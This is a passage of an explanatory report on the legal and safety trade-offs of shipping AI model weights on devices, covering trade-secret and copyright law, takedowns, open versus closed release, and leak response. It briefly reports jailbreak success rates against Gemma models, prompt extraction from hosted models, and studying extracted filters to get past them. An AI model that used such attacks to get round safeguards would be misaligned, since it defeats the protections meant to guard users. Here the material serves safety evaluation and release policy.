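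Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exceptions to section 1201. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exception to test generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs. The Copyright Office narrowed the request to hosted models and recommended refusing it, because it found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies that controlled the platforms, not from section 1201 (Federal Register, 2024). According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office also clarified that common AI research techniques don't violate the section on their own.

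People who study on-device models can still rely on an exception for good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. It should last until October 2030, because the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists only one exception, for repairing medical devices, that the Office won't recommend renewing without further evidence.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

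Trade secret law doesn't require a human author, so lawyers often recommend it for weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) matches each part of an AI system to a type of protection, with copyright for the code and trade secrecy for the weights.

Under American federal law, the developer has to show that it took "reasonable measures" to keep the weights secret, and that they are valuable because other people don't know them and can't readily discover them by proper means. The measures don't have to be perfect. Encryption, limits on staff access and a licence that forbids extraction would all help. A developer that left the weights in a readable file on every customer's laptop would have much more difficulty proving its case.

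The advice to treat a shipped model as public creates a problem here. If the start-up's lawyers found an internal memo saying "this model is public from launch", they could use it to argue that the developer never regarded the weights as secret. The developer can avoid this by writing that it assumes a leak when it makes safety decisions, but still considers the weights confidential and protects them.

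Reverse engineering is the larger obstacle to a trade secret claim. Federal law allows people to obtain a trade secret by taking a product apart to learn how it works (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). The laptop's owner bought it lawfully, so without a binding contract, they were probably entitled to discover the weights. Someone who stole a prototype from the developer's office would not have this defence, even if the file were identical.

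In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, the trade secret scholar Hrdy (2025) recalls asking a conference panel in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several panellists laughed. Extracting a model from a laptop is more clearly possible, but whether the licence makes extraction illegal is a harder question.

American law counts a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy as "improper means". The developer would argue that the device's owner took on such a duty by accepting a licence that bans extraction. The owner would reply that a standard licence can't turn lawful reverse engineering into theft. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) discusses the same dispute over people who trick a hosted model into revealing its hidden instructions. It suggests that a court might treat this as improper, especially if the platform's terms forbid it, or as traditional reverse engineering. The outcome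 could be equally uncertain for extracted weights.

If the extraction was improper, the developer may have a claim against the start-up even without a contract between them. The developer would have to show that the start-up knew, or had reason to know, where the weights came from when it used them. A page titled "extracted from" a well-known product would be good evidence of this. If the page gave no source, the developer could write to the start-up to tell it where the weights came from. The start-up would then find it difficult to claim ignorance about anything it did after receiving the letter.

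The developer has to move quickly, because the weights stop being a trade secret once they are generally known. The organisation that licensed the DVD lock used trade secret law against people who had posted DeCSS, but in 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against one of them because the program had already spread so widely. The studios' case under section 1201 didn't have this weakness, since films keep their copyright after a leak.

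If the laptop's owner used improper means, the developer could still claim damages for the loss of the secret. But once thousands of people have the file, a court is unlikely to use trade secret law to order a new user to stop using it.

### The position in the European Union

Three EU directives could apply if the owner or the start-up were in Europe:

| Directive | What it offers the developer | Main difficulty |
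|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets (2016) | Claims against people who unlawfully obtain or use a secret, and against products that benefit significantly from it | People may take apart a product they lawfully possess unless a valid duty prevents them |
| Software (2009) | Copyright in computer programs | Weights may not count as a program |
| Database (1996) | A 15-year right to stop people copying substantial parts of a database | Weights may not count as a database, and training creates the numbers instead of collecting them |

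The Trade Secrets Directive is close to American law, including in its rule for third parties. The start-up would be liable if it ought to have known that someone had unlawfully used or disclosed the secret.

The Software Directive gives lawful users of a program some rights that a contract can't take away. They may observe, study and test the program while running it, and may decompile it when this is indispensable for making another program work with it. If weights count as part of a program, the developer gets copyright in them but has to accept these rights. Otherwise the developer loses that copyright, but the directive no longer stops it from banning extraction in the licence. Neither reading gives the laptop's owner a right to post the complete model.

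The EU also has a special database right, which doesn't depend on creativity and has no general American equivalent. It requires a collection of independent items that are arranged systematically and that people can access individually. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (Sousa e Silva, 2024) examines whether weights could qualify. Anyone can look up a single weight in a file, but the number means nothing to a person by itself. On the other hand, the EU's highest court has interpreted "database" broadly and accepted that a topographical map can be one.

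The investment test may be harder to pass. The same court held in 2004 that money spent on obtaining, checking or presenting existing data counts, but money spent on creating data doesn't. A developer spends most of its training budget on producing weights that didn't exist before. The right also belongs mainly to makers based in the EU, so an American developer might not qualify even if its weights did.

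### The licence and who accepted it

Google, Apple and Microsoft all have terms that restrict reverse engineering:

- **Gemini Nano in Chrome.** Google's general terms of service forbid users to reverse engineer its machine learning models to extract trade secrets, except where the law allows it.
- **Apple's models.** The macOS licence bars decompiling, reverse engineering and decrypting Apple's software, again with an exception for rights that a contract can't remove.
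- **Phi Silica.** The Windows licence contains a similar ban. It matters less for Phi-4-mini, the model in Edge, because Microsoft has also published that model under a permissive licence.

Google's terms for developers who use its hosted models through the Gemini API are more explicit. Henderson and Lemley quote them as forbidding attempts to "extract or replicate the underlying models (e.g., parameter weights)". A developer shipping its own model could put an equally clear ban in the product's licence, which buyers would have to accept.

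Most American courts enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them. A box that the user must tick is better evidence of notice than a link at the bottom of a page. Users may have accepted Google's general terms when they installed Chrome, but they would have clearer notice of a rule about Gemini Nano if the browser asked them before downloading the model.

Even a properly accepted contract term can be unenforceable, because American copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create similar rights. This rule, called preemption, can apply even to material that has no copyright. Henderson and Lemley describe a split between the courts. In 1996, one appeals court held in *ProCD* that a contract between two parties is different from copyright and therefore enforceable. In 2022, another rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had copied its transcriptions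 in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court decided that the company was trying to use a contract to control copying.

Courts might be more willing to enforce a ban on extracting weights than the terms in the Genius case, because the ban forbids taking a product apart as well as copying. But courts disagree about such bans too. In 1988, one American appeals court refused to enforce a software license's ban on decompiling, which relied on a Louisiana law. In 2003, another enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering.

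If the ban holds, the developer can sue the laptop's owner for breach of contract. But it would first have to find out who was behind the false name, and the owner may not have enough money to cover even a fraction of the loss. The developer can't sue the start-up for breach, because the start-up never agreed to the licence. As Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." The developer would have a better chance against the start-up if it could show that the start-up had paid or encouraged the owner to extract the file.

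### What takedown requests have achieved

A developer's first response to a leak will probably be to ask the download site to remove the weights. American law encourages sites to comply with copyright complaints by protecting them from liability if they remove the material promptly. The developer doesn't need a judge's approval, so this is much quicker than suing the start-up.

In 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a language model, to approved researchers. The full model was online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). On 20 March Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. GitHub applied the request to the project and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

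One letter therefore had a large immediate effect, at least on a single site. In it, Meta called itself the "copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights", which avoided committing it to a copyright claim alone. Meta also complained to Hugging Face. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public notice on that site, osanseviero reported one such request and invited Meta and the uploader to comment.

The effect didn't last. Henderson and Lemley report that people began contesting the requests and that Meta gave up as the model spread. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the next version, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use, so it had much less reason to pursue copies of the first.

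The takedown procedure favours a developer only until somebody files a counter-notice. GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* explains that GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant has gone to court. The developer therefore has to decide whether to let a judge rule on its copyright. Losing would set a precedent against every other company with a leaked model, so a cautious developer may prefer to leave the question open.

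Copies of Gemini Nano were on Hugging Face for months, but this is weak evidence about whether takedown requests work, because there is no public sign that Google made one. Google may have decided that an experimental model wasn't worth a dispute, especially when it was already giving away its similar Gemma models.

A developer should still prepare a takedown request before launch. It can ask a site to enforce its own rules against stolen material, and can also make a copyright claim if it has a good-faith basis for one. It should also look for reposted and converted copies, because removing the original upload won't remove them.

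### Companies, anonymous users and foreign states

The real case closest to the imaginary start-up's comes from China. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, used a model to turn people in live video into cartoon characters. The company Yiruike later offered a similar effect in its camera app, B612. National Law Review reports that the Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found them nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which process images. Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences.

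Douyin won a lawsuit over its AI model on 31 March 2025. MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025) reports that the ruling came on appeal, and China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes it as the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The court relied on a general rule about fair competition, so it didn't have to find a human author. In September 2025 China's Supreme People's Court included a dispute over model weights in its list of typical unfair-competition cases, which it publishes to help courts decide similar cases consistently (National Law Review, *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, 2025).

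Proving that a company copied weights can be fairly easy once a court orders it to hand over its model. If each weight can take four equally common values, two unrelated models of the same shape would agree on about a quarter of their weights by chance. An exact copy would agree on all of them, and adding a separate LoRA would leave those weights unchanged. The comparison wouldn't work if the company had used the leaked model only to train a new one.

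The start-up has good reasons to avoid the extracted weights even if the developer's legal claims are uncertain. Suppose switching to a free open-weight model would cost it $50,000, and it sees a 20 percent chance of losing $1 million in a lawsuit over the extracted one. The expected loss from the lawsuit is $200,000, so it should switch. Investors and large customers may also ask where the weights came from. But if the extracted model would earn the start-up $500,000 more than the free one, these risks might not deter it.

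Anonymous users have less to lose. The developer may be able to make a site reveal an account's details, but those details could lead to a false name or to someone abroad with no money. Still, the case of the Denuvo cracking group member who cited legal action suggests that legal threats do work on some of these people.

A foreign intelligence service has little reason to worry about any of these claims. It can buy the laptop through an intermediary and use the weights privately, and the developer may never find out. Even if the developer does, governments are immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, with limited exceptions, and the people who extracted the weights are unlikely to travel anywhere they could be sued.

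## Choosing to open, ship closed or host, and what follows release

A developer that publishes its weights avoids most of these legal disputes, because everyone already has permission to use the model. Google publishes Gemma 4 E2B and E4B and builds Gemini Nano 4 on them. Apple ships its on-device models without publishing the weights. Both companies keep their most capable models on servers.

### What Google publishes and what it keeps

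Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models. Google can't revoke that permission. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five sizes. The smallest are E2B and E4B, where "E" stands for "effective". E2B has about 5 billion parameters, but nearly half are in lookup tables, and only 2.3 billion count towards its effective size. E4B has 8 billion, of which 4.5 billion are effective.

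Gemini Nano 4 comes in a Fast version based on E2B and a Full version based on E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*. Google has said little about how these versions differ from the public E2B and E4B models. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, describes Nano 4 as "optimized for performance and quality", and Google promises app developers "additional performance optimizations". Google doesn't explain these optimisations or offer them for download in either announcement.

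But much of the work needed to run Gemma 4 on a phone is public. Google publishes versions that mix 2-bit and 4-bit weights, which cut the memory for E2B's text model from 4.6 to 0.8 gigabytes and for E4B's from 9.0 to 2.3. In May, Google's *Accelerating Gemma 4* added drafters for every model size. These small models guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks all at once, making Gemma 4 up to three times as fast. In July, Google presented a version of E2B for the AI chip in its Pixel phones.

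For particular features, Google has shipped earlier versions of Nano with LoRA add-ons, which it trains when the base model alone isn't good enough. It does not appear to have published such add-ons for Nano 4, or the filters that Android runs around the model. Someone who extracts Nano 4 from a new Pixel will therefore get a tuned variant of a model they could have downloaded legally. A researcher who tests Gemma 4 hasn't tested exactly what is on the phone, so Google still has to test the shipped files itself.

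Google's *Gemma 4* says the company chose the licence after feedback from developers. It also mentions flexibility and "digital sovereignty", meaning customers' control over their own data, infrastructure and models. Hassabis gave the risk of extraction as a further reason. He also told Y Combinator that nobody has enough spare computing power to build two separate frontier models. Using one small model for both Gemma and Nano avoids that kind of duplication.

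The policy also helps Google's business. Code written for Gemma 4 in April would work on Nano 4, so app developers had about four months to prepare before the first Nano 4 phones appeared. Li, in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, lists four Pixels and three Samsung foldables as those first phones. People have downloaded Gemma models of all generations over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants.

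In return, Google gives up control over how Gemma 4 is used. Rivals can build products on it, and Google can't withdraw the licence from a fraudster because Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses. Google says in its technical report that it shares models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". It tested the models without safety filters and found few violations of its policies at any model size.

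Those tests show how the models behave with their trained refusals in place. The report's account of safety doesn't describe retraining the models to be harmful, so outsiders can't check how Google weighed the worst case. The two phone-sized models probably pose little risk in areas that need long, skilled work, since E2B scored 3 percent and E4B 8 percent on a set of hard command-line tasks, compared with 36 percent for the largest Gemma 4 model.

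### What Apple gains and loses by staying closed

Apple emphasises privacy and close integration with its operating systems when it explains its on-device models. Those are reasons to run a model locally, and they would apply equally if Apple published the weights. Apple did not say in its announcement why it withholds them. It may want features that other phones lack, or its agreement with Google may limit what it can publish, but neither explanation is confirmed.

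Keeping models closed makes them easier to change. Simon found that Apple had stopped supporting other developers' add-ons in its 2026 operating systems while continuing to use its own. He assumes that add-ons trained for last year's base model would break with every update. Apple also runs two safety models of 300 million parameters each in a separate process, so it can replace them without changing the main model.

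Some of this freedom restricts app developers. Apple (2025) gave them direct access to its on-device model through a software framework, but they can't tune the current model or keep using a version that works well for their app. An app that depends on precise wording in the model's answers may need fixing after an operating system update. With Gemma 4, a developer could include a chosen version in the app and keep it, although the app would be much larger.

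Outsiders also know less about Apple's model, Core Advanced. Simon reported in October 2026 that it had no published model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its limits. He worked out some details himself, including that a 4.95-gigabyte file holds all 20 billion parameters, at about 2 bits each.

Apple has its own source of feedback. iOS 27, released on 14 September, lets users opt in to sharing data to improve the company's models (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). This may help Apple find ordinary faults, but it is less likely to reveal misuse, since people who misuse a model have little reason to turn the setting on.

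### What publication adds to an expected leak

Publishing a model increases both its benefits and its harm, even if the developer assumes that the shipped model will leak. This is because a published model, unlike most extracted copies, works for everyone on the first day.

Outside testing is one of the main benefits of releasing weights openly. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used automatically evolved prompts to attack three generations of Gemma. The attacks succeeded 19.0 percent of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7 percent on Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent on Gemma 4. The exact figures are uncertain because each model had only three runs, but the order was the same in every run. Gemma 4 still did badly on misinformation, where 52.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

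Researchers could do some of this with a closed model, since any script on a current Mac can send prompts to Apple's model. But an operating system update may replace the model, and then nobody can repeat the comparison without a machine that hasn't been updated. Published weights stay available, so others can check a developer's claim of improvement.

Other tests need the weights. For *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), researchers at a hackathon trained a tool that separates E2B's internal activity into simpler patterns, and used it to study how the model refuses dangerous biology questions. Apple's licence would probably stop a careful researcher from trying this on Core Advanced, but someone planning to misuse the model would worry less about it. A closed release can therefore discourage the people a developer most wants to examine the model.

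A clear licence also attracts companies that would not use an extracted file. Gemma 4, across all sizes, had over 60 million downloads in its first few weeks. Some of those companies will be the developer's competitors, who could use the published model in their own products without legal risk.

Publication also increases the harm, because it reaches people who could not have extracted the file or made a poor conversion work. Suppose one download in a million leads to a serious fraud that the person could not otherwise have carried out. A hard-to-use extracted copy with 5,000 downloads would lead to 0.005 such frauds on average, and a published model with 60 million downloads would lead to 60.

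If an equally useful model is already free, that rate should be close to zero, and the number of downloads matters much less. The developer can't measure the rate directly. Its best evidence comes from retraining its own model and existing open-weight models in the same way, then comparing them.

A developer can also choose how much to publish. Google offers both full-precision and quantized weights, and the full-precision weights make heavy retraining easier for everyone. If a developer published only the quantized file it ships, it would give away no more than a successful extraction would, and researchers could test the exact model customers have.

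### Three models, three decisions

Imagine that the developer of the message-writing model, which passed its tests once the sales conversations were gone from its training data, now has three models to release. The first is that 3-billion-parameter model, which it plans to use for summaries. The others are a 20-billion-parameter assistant that controls apps by voice, and a frontier model. All these figures are invented:

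| | 3B summariser | 20B assistant | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it run locally? | Yes; the company promised that messages stay on the phone | Yes; people given a hosted version used it 25% less | No |
| Hacking tasks completed after retraining (limit 40%) | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| Best open-weight model on the same tasks | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Volunteers fooled after retraining (limit 60%) | 33% | 51% | 74% |
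| Best comparable open-weight model on the same test | 34% | 49% | 66% |
| Income that a leak would end | $0.1 million | $12 million | $2 billion |
| Decision | Publish | Ship closed | Host |

The summariser is an easy case for open release. It must be on the phone, and it is no more dangerous than models people can already download. Free models summarise about as well, so keeping it secret gains the developer almost nothing, while publishing it lets outsiders test it.

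The decision depends most on the scam test. The summariser's first version failed it, so the developer would have had to keep that version on a server. If the summariser had been safe but much better than the free alternatives, the developer would have shipped it closed. The developer should also check that attacks developed on the summariser don't work unusually well on the frontier model used to train it.

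The assistant is within both limits and only 2 points above the comparison model on scams, so the developer could safely publish it. The reason to keep it closed is commercial. Suppose its advantage fades with a time constant of six months, and that protection costing $1 million would delay extraction by four months on average. The formula from the study of AACS, the Blu-ray lock, gives the share of the income that the developer would keep:

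4 / (4 + 6) = 40 percent

That is $4.8 million, or $3.8 million after paying for the protection. Publishing would be better only if it brought in more than $3.8 million in some other way, such as by attracting app developers. If the protection lasted only one month on average, the developer would keep a seventh of the income, about $1.7 million, and publishing would be better if it brought in more than $0.7 million.

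The developer might reverse this decision if a competitor published an equally good assistant, because the income would then disappear whether or not anyone extracted the file. If people in the trial had used the hosted version only 2 percent less, the developer should have hosted the assistant and put just a small speech model on the device.

The frontier model doesn't need to run locally and is far above the limit for hacking. Hosting is clearly right, although a comparison based on general quality could make it look overcautious. The technical report for Gemma 4 includes a ranking from June 2026 in which people compared chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 1508, and the best open-weight model, GLM 5.1, scored 1475. On this scale, a lead of *d* points means that people should prefer the stronger model with probability

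1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 33-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 55 percent. This small gap doesn't show that publishing a leading model would add almost nothing to what is already available, because pleasant answers to everyday questions are a poor measure of danger. In British and American government tests of the open-weight model Kimi K3, the best American models got much further through a simulated attack than it did.

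The decision to host the frontier model would change only if the model became both less dangerous and less commercially valuable. If a competitor published an equally capable model, the marginal risk would fall, but the developer's model would still be over the fixed limit. If the developer removed the hacking ability and confirmed that retraining didn't bring it back, the $2 billion would still be a good reason to keep the weights private.

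### Updating and withdrawing a shipped model

The developer can still change the assistant once it is on people's devices. Some updates carry very little safety risk. *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, 2026) describes one that Google sent to Pixel 9 and 10 phones. It added a drafter to Gemini Nano v3 and left the model's weights unchanged. Some features ran at least 50 percent faster, depending on the task.

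The main model checks every token that the drafter predicts and rejects any it would not have generated itself, so the drafter doesn't change the answers. Google therefore did not need to repeat its tests of those answers, provided the software worked correctly. It is now studying whether to accept some inexact predictions, which would make the model even faster, but the answers could change and Google would have to test them again.

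A safety correction is meant to change the answers, so it always needs new tests. The developer has three places to make one:

- **A separate filter.** This is small and quick to replace, and the main model stays the same.
- **An add-on for one feature.** This is also small, but it only changes the features that use it.
- **The base model.** This can fix problems everywhere, but it takes longest.

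Besides the large download, a new base model in Chrome always needs a new set of add-ons, according to Google, so in an emergency the developer may have to retrain and test every add-on before replacing the base. Keeping the previous base and its matching add-ons ready to restore can save time. Websites can't check which version of Gemini Nano they are using, so they can't refuse to run on a faulty one.

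If the developer can't correct a faulty model, the next step is to withdraw it. The developer has to stop offering the faulty version as well as delete the file, because Chrome downloads the model again when a website next requests it. On Android, many apps share a single copy of Gemini Nano (Muntenescu and Gaymond, *Gemini Nano on device*, 2026), so one withdrawal could disable features in all of them. Each feature needs a planned substitute, such as a hosted model or a message explaining that the feature is unavailable.

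Neither method reaches every device. If an app is on 100 million phones and 5 percent never receive the update, 5 million phones still run the faulty model. The developer can contact some of those users or block old versions from its online services, but it can't do either with extracted or published copies. It can release a corrected version of a published model, but each user decides whether to install it.

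Sometimes an update can make extracted copies of a model less useful. If somebody extracts an image filter to learn how to get past it, the developer can send phones a new filter that the old tricks don't defeat. If the extracted model writes scams, updating the phones doesn't make the copy less useful. The developer can only help others defend themselves, for example by giving messaging companies samples of the model's writing.

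### The day an extracted copy appears

The developer should write its plan before launch and name the person responsible for each step. A short version might be:

1. **Confirm it.** Compare the posted file with every version shipped, and save the file, the page and the account name as evidence. It may be a fake, or an open-weight model with a new name.
2. **Find out what else is exposed.** Check whether the same method would also extract the add-ons, the filters or the next model. If it would, delay the next model until its release has been approved on the assumption that it will leak too.
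3. **Reread the worst-case tests.** If the copy can do something the tests missed, tell the people who could be harmed and start on a new filter or other defence that day.
4. **Send the takedown requests.** Start with the download site, then write to any company using the file.
5. **Tell those affected.** This includes the company that supplied the teacher model, if there was one, and any regulator that requires a report. Users will want to know whether the file contains their data.
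6. **Search again after a week.** Look for converted and renamed copies, and for versions without refusals.
7. **Reconsider publishing.** If the copy is already widespread, an official release would at least give people documentation and a file that nobody has tampered with.

The third step should be quick if the developer planned properly, because the developer approved the release on the assumption that the weights would leak. If the leak leads to an urgent meeting about whether the model is dangerous, the developer didn't settle that question before launch.

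The developer should take the last step, an official release, only if the model passes the tests for publication on that day, even though releasing it would make the leak look less embarrassing. A few hundred downloads of a poor conversion do much less harm than an official release would, and removal requests may still keep the number of downloads low.

### Signs of a bad decision

Someone reviewing a release can find most serious mistakes by reading the documents and asking a few questions. These are the clearest warnings:

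- **The safety case needs the file to stay secret.** Cross out every sentence that relies on encryption, the licence or a filter on the device. If the remaining argument no longer shows that the model is safe to ship, the developer should host it.
- **The developer tested a different model.** The tests may have used the full-precision version, the published base without its add-ons, or the finished app with all its filters switched on.
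- **The comparison is unfair.** The developer retrained its own model towards harm but not the open-weight models it compared it with, or it compared general quality because those numbers were easier to find.
- **Nobody can say what users would lose if the model were hosted.** "Our competitors run theirs locally" is not an answer.
- **The model is much larger than its features need.** The developer has accepted the risk of a 20-billion-parameter leak to improve a feature that works with one billion.
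- **"It will leak anyway" is the whole case for publishing.** The developer hasn't estimated how many more people would use a published model than an extracted one, or what they would do with it.
- **Nobody has practised a withdrawal.** The team has an update system but has never used it to remove a model from test devices and check that it stays removed.
- **The decision has no expiry date.** The developer approved the release once and will keep shipping new versions under the same approval, even with a different teacher or a much more capable base model.
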